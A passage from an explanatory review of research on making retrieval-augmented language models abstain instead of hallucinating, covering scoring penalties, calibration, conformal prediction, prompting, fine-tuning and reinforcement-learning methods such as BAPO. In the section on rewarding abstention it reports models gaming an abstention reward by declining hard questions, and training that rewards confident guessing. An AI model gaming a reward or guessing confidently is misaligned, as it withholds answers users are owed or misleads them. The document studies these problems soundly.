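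A single penalty can't represent every use. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which depends on the question, the application and the user. The choice of penalty also affects the rankings on AA-Omniscience. With no penalty, GPT-5.5 would rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Opus 4.7. Gemini leads the three at a penalty of 1, and Opus 4.7 would lead at a penalty of 9.

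One proposed solution is to state the confidence threshold in the question. A prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and explain how many points it loses for an error. Some school and university entrance exams already work this way. A model that adjusts to the stated threshold could score best at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to have the right level of caution. Testers could also check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises.

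AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but doesn't give an exact penalty. Models might abstain more if they knew the penalty for a wrong answer was 9, so the rankings above show only how their existing answers would score under that penalty.

Another objection is that a penalty can favour models that rarely answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among their 36. At a penalty of 3, it would score higher than all four models in the AA-Omniscience table. That ranking may be right for someone who can't check the answers, but it makes the score useless for choosing a model that has to answer questions. None of the 36 models came close to abstaining on every question, since each attempted at least 42% of them.

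The rule also penalizes all errors equally, whether the model gives the wrong year for a real decision or invents a decision, and whether it hedges its guess or states it firmly. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend them as an improvement on right and wrong alone.

### Combining confidence with sufficient context

A system needs a good estimate of *p* to follow any such rule. Joren and colleagues combined a software label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's confidence in its own answer. They rejected the simplest approach, abstaining whenever the label is "insufficient", because models answer many of those questions correctly, such as the 14 in the example.

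They measured the confidence of open models by sampling 20 responses to each question and asking the model five times whether the answer was correct. This would have cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the more likely one.

To label whether the context was sufficient, they used FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that is cheaper to run than Gemini 1.5 Pro. FLAMe can read only short texts, so they split the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any piece was. This could miss cases where the answer depends on facts in two pieces.

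A logistic regression then predicted whether the answer would be a hallucination. In general form:

log-odds of an error = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficient

Here *sufficient* is 1 or 0. Fitting the regression to questions with known answers sets the three weights. The system abstains if the predicted risk is too high. A very large weight on *sufficient* would reproduce the simple rule, and a weight of zero would make the decision depend only on the model's confidence. Because the regression runs separately from the model that writes the answers, a developer can make a medical tool stricter than a creative one without retraining either model.

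The combination raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% compared with confidence alone, depending on the model, dataset and coverage. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. Neither model could gain anything at full coverage, because the system never abstains there.

For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the sufficient-context label a weight of zero, so the two curves were identical. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think Gemma's confidence was already enough to predict most of the errors. Knowing that the context is sufficient does little to predict whether an answer is correct if the model usually fails to combine the facts in that context.

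These gains are modest for the extra computing involved, and the models date from 2024. The curve is also hard to use in practice. A researcher can rank a finished set of questions and have the model answer the safest 70%, but a live system receives one question at a time. It has to use a threshold chosen on earlier questions, and its coverage will change if later ones are harder.

### Confidence when the passages are irrelevant

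Irrelevant passages can make the confidence signal less reliable. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.81, and one given with 20% confidence has 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25.

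They measured confidence in several ways. One was agreement, where the model answered each question 16 times and its confidence was the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They also asked models to state a probability. The table shows results for a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones, using the simplest of their prompts for stated confidence.

| Measure | Language | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
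|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement | Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated confidence | English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence | Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse when all the passages are irrelevant. When confidence was measured by agreement, calibration clearly worsened on the English questions. On the Chinese questions it barely changed, and it improved slightly under another consistency measure. The calibration of stated confidence was very poor to begin with and improved in both languages, perhaps because the models had claimed to be sure of nearly everything and irrelevant passages made them less sure.

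They attribute the worsening to questions the model could already answer. Irrelevant passages made the model get more of these wrong, while its confidence became scattered and too high for its accuracy. Repeated sampling can't fully correct for this, because all 16 responses are based on the same passages. If a nearly relevant passage about a residential tenant misleads the model in one response, it may well do so in most of them, and their agreement will look like confidence.

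The scores leave out abstentions, which were more common with irrelevant passages, so the columns don't cover exactly the same questions. But the score for agreement differs greatly between irrelevant passages and one useful passage in both languages. The measure works best when the search has succeeded and is less dependable when the decision whether to abstain matters most.

Comparing a model's confidence with and without documents can help decide when it should answer. Zhou and colleagues first checked whether the model seemed able to answer from memory and how much the passages changed its uncertainty. They applied the abstention threshold only if it seemed unable to. With ten irrelevant passages, an ordinary threshold made an untrained model abstain on 77% of the questions it should have answered. The two-stage method reduced this to 28% and lowered the rate of wrong answers on those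 questions from 14.5% to 10.4%. They tested it with only irrelevant passages and tuned the thresholds on a separate set of questions, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary searches.

### Guarantees and their assumption

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can guarantee an error rate even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The methods use a calibration set, which is a sample of questions with known answers. One version, called conformal risk control, can set an abstention threshold in three steps:

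1. Run the system on *n* calibration questions and record the confidence and correctness of each answer.
2. For each possible threshold, count *w*, the wrong answers that the system would show.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target error rate.

With 500 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 24 wrong answers. Adding one to allow for a wrong answer to the next question gives 25 out of 501, just under 5%. The chance that the system shows a wrong answer to that question is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions.

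The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system abstains more. A system that never answers meets any target, so meeting the target doesn't show that a system is useful. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all questions asked, not just those answered. A system that answered 10% of questions and got half of those wrong would meet the 5% target with a selective accuracy of 50%.

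To guarantee a system's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer, a developer needs an upper limit on its error rate. If the system answers 200 calibration questions and gets ten wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 8%. A developer who tries many thresholds and picks the best needs a further correction, because that threshold may have done well by luck.

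All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new question and the calibration questions are equally likely to have come in any order. The assumption fails if lawyers start asking about a different area of law, so a threshold set using everyday rent disputes may not suit questions about commercial lifts. It also fails if the developer updates the model or the collection and keeps the old threshold.

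Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across questions. A legal tool could meet a 5% target by making errors on 2% of common questions and 20% of rare ones. A lawyer who asks only rare questions would face the 20% error rate. Separate thresholds for each type of question can fix this, but each needs its own calibration set, and known answers are hardest to collect for obscure points of law.

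### Returning fewer items

A system that answers with a list can leave out the doubtful entries instead of abstaining entirely, so the penalty rule applies to each entry. If the system finds five candidate decisions for the lawyer, with chances of 95%, 90%, 50%, 30% and 10% of being genuine and on point, then at a penalty of 3 it should return only the first two, for an expected score of 1.4. Returning all five would raise the expected number of genuine, relevant decisions from 1.85 to 2.75, but lower the expected score to −4.

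Scoring the list as a whole encourages even shorter lists. In Kalai and colleagues' basic framework, a response with any falsehood is an error, although they say it would be natural to count degrees of error in longer answers. If the entries are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is about 86% with the first two decisions, 43% with the first three, and about 1% with all five.

Much like right-or-wrong scoring, a request for exactly five decisions encourages models to guess, because an empty place counts as a failure and an invented entry might pass. Telling models that fewer items are enough, as Barali and Paudel did, brings back the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, since models may then leave out real decisions as well as invented ones.

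Coverage is harder to measure for lists, since it should be the number of relevant decisions the system returned divided by the number that exist. A tester who wrote the document can count the relevant decisions in it, but nobody knows how many decisions on broken lifts exist outside the collection. False entries are easier to control. Raising the threshold can only remove entries, so a developer could use the three conformal steps with *w* as the number of calibration lists containing at least one false entry.

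The third candidate, with its 50% chance, might still be the decision that wins the case. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer tells users where to find reliable information. A legal research system could give two decisions as its answer and list the third separately, to be looked up in the court's records.

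## Prompting and training models to abstain

A confidence threshold filters answers after the model has written them. Developers can also try to change what the model writes, either by telling it in the prompt that it may abstain or by training it on examples where "I don't know" is the right response. Both approaches have reduced wrong answers, but they usually also make the model abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. Few researchers have tested them on kinds of missing evidence that the prompt or training examples didn't cover.

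### Instructions and examples

Xie and colleagues tried three prompt changes on six models with search. The first told the models that abstaining was a valid response to an unanswerable question, the second added examples of appropriate abstention, and the third made the model judge whether the question was answerable before answering. The table also includes the negative evidence they added to the collection.

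| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Self-evaluation | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. The instruction raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's correct abstentions by 16.3 points with no loss of correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B gained 17.2 points but lost 5.5 points in correct answers, and o4-mini gained only 3.3 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the instruction raised correct abstentions from 47.6% to 53.2%, while examples raised them to 67.1%.

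Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how many questions are unanswerable. About half of the questions in this benchmark are, which favors any method that increases abstention. The instruction raised scores by 10 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 1.5 on answerable ones. If avoiding a wrong answer is worth as much as keeping a right one, the instruction helps only when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. That threshold would be lower for a lawyer, who has more to lose from a wrong answer.

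The test also included no ordinary questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Mohammadi's pilot came closer to that situation, and a one-sentence instruction removed nearly all the unsupported claims in that pilot.

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that searched Wikipedia before answering. On HotpotQA, the instruction raised selective accuracy from 51.5% to 62.1%, and the share of all questions answered correctly rose by one point. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, selective accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, and the share answered correctly fell from 43.0% to 35.5%. That drop contradicts the paper's description of the prompt as improving selective accuracy without sacrificing correct answers.

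Prompting can also fail completely, as it did for Setiawan's small models when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to answer despite irrelevant passages. Neither model abstained on any of 3,000 questions, even with examples of abstention in the prompt. The original Llama 2 models never abstained in this test either, although Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the other researchers' training.

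### Choosing the "I don't know" examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To teach abstention, a developer has to decide which questions should have "I don't know" as the target response. One careful procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times without documents, and treat the answer as known if enough of the responses are right.
2. Check whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer.
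3. Use the correct answer as the target if the model knows it or the passages contain it, and "I don't know" if neither is true.
4. Train the model to produce the target when given the question and the passages.

Skipping the first step may train the model to withhold answers it has already learned, and skipping the second may train it to abstain even when the retrieved text contains the answer. The model may also learn to guess if many questions it should answer with "I don't know" keep their original answers as training targets.

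Joren and colleagues may have run into that last problem. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets. In one version, they kept all the correct answers as targets. In two others, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", at random in one and only where the context was insufficient in the other.

| Training | Musique: right | Musique: abstained | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
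|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Both versions trained with "I don't know" examples abstained less than the untrained model and gave more wrong answers. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning can increase abstention while reducing correct answers, but the table supports this only in comparison with the model trained on correct answers alone.

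The choice of examples may explain the result. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions that Joren and colleagues drew on had sufficient context, so roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples lacked it. They changed the answers to at most 400 of those to "I don't know". The other 700 or so trained the model to give answers that its passages didn't support. They also kept the version of each model that gave the most correct answers, which favors guessing. They tested the models on the same two datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would affect other kinds of questions.

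### Training with and without passages

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen-2.5-7B. R-tuning, which uses no passages, trains the model to respond "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. In-context fine-tuning includes passages in the training examples. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the model was trained to give the correct answer if it knew it and to say "I don't know" if it didn't.

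When the model received ten irrelevant passages, R-tuning raised the share of questions it refused but should have been able to answer from 35.5% to 67.8%. Training with irrelevant passages lowered that share to 27.0%. The table shows all the outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. The last row shows a version also trained on examples with useful passages.

| Training | Ten irrelevant: right | Abstained | Wrong | One useful, nine irrelevant: right | Abstained | Wrong |
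|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 36.3 | 53.0 | 86.3 | 0 | 13.7 |
| R-tuning | 8.3 | 71.7 | 20.0 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Irrelevant passages | 33.3 | 42.3 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 23.0 | 12.7 |
| Irrelevant and useful passages | 41.0 | 6.0 | 53.0 | 82.7 | 0 | 17.3 |

When the search failed, the model trained with irrelevant passages gave three times as many right answers as the model without that training, and fewer than half as many wrong ones. It had apparently learned to ignore the passages and use its parametric memory. But when one passage did contain the answer, the trained model abstained on 23 questions and gave only one fewer wrong answer than the other model.

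The overall accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report understates this loss of right answers. Accuracy falls from 86.3% for the untrained model to 83.0% after R-tuning and 78.7% after training on irrelevant passages. Those figures count an abstention as correct if the model couldn't answer from memory, even when the answer was in the passage. If only right answers count, the model trained on irrelevant passages drops 22 points instead of eight.

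Adding useful passages to the training examples nearly removed that drawback, but the model then almost stopped abstaining when all the passages were irrelevant. A legal search tool would need to do well in both situations, and none of these versions did. R-tuning and training on irrelevant passages each caused problems in a situation that the training examples didn't cover. Zhou and colleagues tested only these near misses, not other kinds of gaps.

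### Training on pairs of responses

Sun and colleagues followed all four steps but trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of single targets. They built 10,000 pairs based on what the model knew and what the passages contained.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
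| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know", or a wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know", or a wrong answer given with or without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any wrong answer, or the correct one |

In the last row, the correct answer is a rejected response because the model would have no basis for giving it, and rewarding it could encourage guessing.

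Their training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. As Sun and colleagues write it, the loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly the gap between the two responses affects the loss. The loss can fall just because the rejected response becomes less probable, even if the preferred one doesn't become more probable. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained the model directly on the preferred responses. Without this added training, it abstained on only 3.5% of the questions in the last row.

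With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter model that had never abstained did so on 65.0% of those questions. But about 38% of its abstentions were on questions whose answers it knew or had in its passages. When only the passages contained the answer, its share of correct answers fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. This drop may be avoidable, because the same share rose by one or two points for two other models.

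Sun and colleagues also tested choosing the training targets without considering the passages. With these targets, the share of right answers when only the passages contained the answer fell to 23.1%. This supports the idea that R-tuning makes models neglect useful passages because its targets depend only on the model's memory.

The training and test questions came from the same three datasets, with passages from the same search system. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) later tested two of these models on less familiar material. One answered all 289 questions in an astronomy set, and only 27 of its answers counted as correct.

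The scoring explains part of that poor result. In 104 of the 289 cases, the passages included both the right answer and misleading text, and Won and colleagues accepted only abstention. The model had been trained to answer whenever a passage contained the answer. But it also answered the 86 questions whose passages lacked the answer, although it had been trained to abstain in such cases unless it could answer without the passages. Abstention learned on general questions evidently doesn't always carry over to a specialist field such as law.

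### Why search agents learn to answer regardless

Many developers train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the steps in the more successful attempts more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the usual reward is 1 for a final answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else, the same right-or-wrong scoring used in most tests.

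A common method compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, of which one is a lucky guess, six are wrong, and one is an abstention. The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess has an advantage of about 2.6, while the wrong answers and the abstention each have about −0.4. Training makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer. If no attempt is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if abstaining was sensible.

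Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained in this way to search. They gave both versions 80 questions and told them to respond "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer. Abstentions fell from 15 (18.75%) to about three (3.65%), while right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to about 36. The sample is small, but the training seems to have replaced abstentions with both correct answers and guesses.

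Training models to reason at length may have a similar effect, since it often uses the same kind of reward. Xie and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions, as evidence that reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining. In their own test of o4-mini with search, raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced correct abstentions from 46.6% to 45.4% and raised correct answers by half a percentage point. The drop in abstentions is only about seven questions, and the test varied how long a trained model reasoned, not how it was trained. In the Minecraft experiment, thinking increased abstention in some models and reduced it in others.

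### Rewarding abstention

Training can also reward abstentions, but models can exploit this reward. Liu and colleagues first gave an extra 0.5 for "I don't know" only when none of the attempts at that question was right. The model still learned to abstain on difficult questions instead of trying to solve them, because abstaining was an easy way to earn a reward.

Their method, boundary-aware policy optimization (BAPO), keeps this reward but limits when it applies:

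- Early in training, it is switched off unless abstentions fall below 5%, so that the model first learns to search.
- Once accuracy stops improving, it applies more widely.
- It stays off for any question on which the model's attempts give many different answers, a sign that it is still exploring.

The limits made a large difference in a 3-billion-parameter model. With the full method, the model abstained on 16.8% of questions and answered 44.8% correctly. Without the limits, abstentions rose to 35.2% and correct answers fell to 37.8%. When every abstention earned the reward, even if another attempt had found the answer, the model abstained on 53.1% of questions and answered 30.6% correctly.

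The table compares two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with the usual reward and one with BAPO. Abstentions and wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Question set | Usual reward: right | Usual reward: wrong | BAPO: right | BAPO: abstained | BAPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 13% | 29% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 11% | 32% |
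| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 70.5% | 29.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 6% | 36% |

BAPO reduced wrong answers on all four sets and lowered right answers by at most 2.5 points. The model trained with it still answered wrongly far more often than it abstained. About 77% of its abstentions were on questions that the model trained with the usual reward also failed to answer correctly in five attempts, so most of them seem justified. That model answered the rest correctly at least once.

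Liu and colleagues trained only on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the other two sets show that the effect carries over to new questions. But all four sets use the same copy of Wikipedia, and all their questions have answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would recognize a false premise or notice that a document is missing from a private collection.

*REIN* (2026) uses a similar rule for training models to abstain. It treats a question as within the model's ability if at least one of several attempts is right, and penalizes abstention on those questions. Which questions qualify depends on the number of attempts, as the paper acknowledges. A model with a 10% chance of being right each time has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. The rule would then discourage abstention on a question that the model usually gets wrong. For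 a legal tool, a developer might prefer to require several right answers, with the number based on the penalty for a wrong one.

### Filtering misleading passages

Won and colleagues use a separate classifier, the Sieve, to catch misleading passages before the main language model reads them. The Sieve has about one fifty-fourth as many parameters as the main model. It reads the question and the retrieved passages together and estimates the probability that the passages mix the right answer with misleading text. If the probability is at least 50%, the system abstains immediately. Otherwise the passages go to the Sage, a model with 8 billion parameters that Won and colleagues fine-tuned to answer, or to abstain when the evidence is missing.

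They trained the Sieve to recognize only one type of misleading passage, in which a plausible wrong name or fact replaces the right one. They then tested it on two new types:

- passages that keep the right answer but deny it, such as "Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world";
- passages that shift the statement to a different subject.

Won and colleagues report that the Sieve also recognized these. Of all these experiments, this one most clearly tests whether a method can handle an unfamiliar kind of bad evidence. But the researchers wrote all three types to a plan, and they acknowledge that real search results can be messier. The Sieve also needed up to 200 labeled examples from each specialist field.

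On 491 medical questions, the system gave 140 incorrect answers, compared with 319 for one of the models trained with Sun and colleagues' method. But it also gave fewer correct answers, about 46 compared with 54, on the 116 questions with good evidence and no misleading text. Won and colleagues used a medical language model as the Sage for this test, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

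Their scoring also favors abstention. When the passages contain both the right answer and a misleading one, the system gets full credit for abstaining, although a careful reader might have worked out which passage to believe. Won and colleagues tried to recover some of those answers by removing one passage at a time and running the Sieve again on the rest. Accuracy on the sets the Sieve had flagged then reached 86.7% in one group of 113 and 94.3% in another of 71.

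This approach depends on having a good passage among the misleading ones. Won and colleagues' three categories cover sets of passages with the answer and no misleading text, sets with both, and sets with neither. They leave out sets with misleading text but no right answer, which resemble the cases where prompting failed for Setiawan's small models. If a lawyer's search returned a blog post about an invented decision and four genuine decisions about unrelated repairs, the passages might not contradict each other. The Sieve learned to find conflicts with a correct passage, so it could well let the invented decision through.
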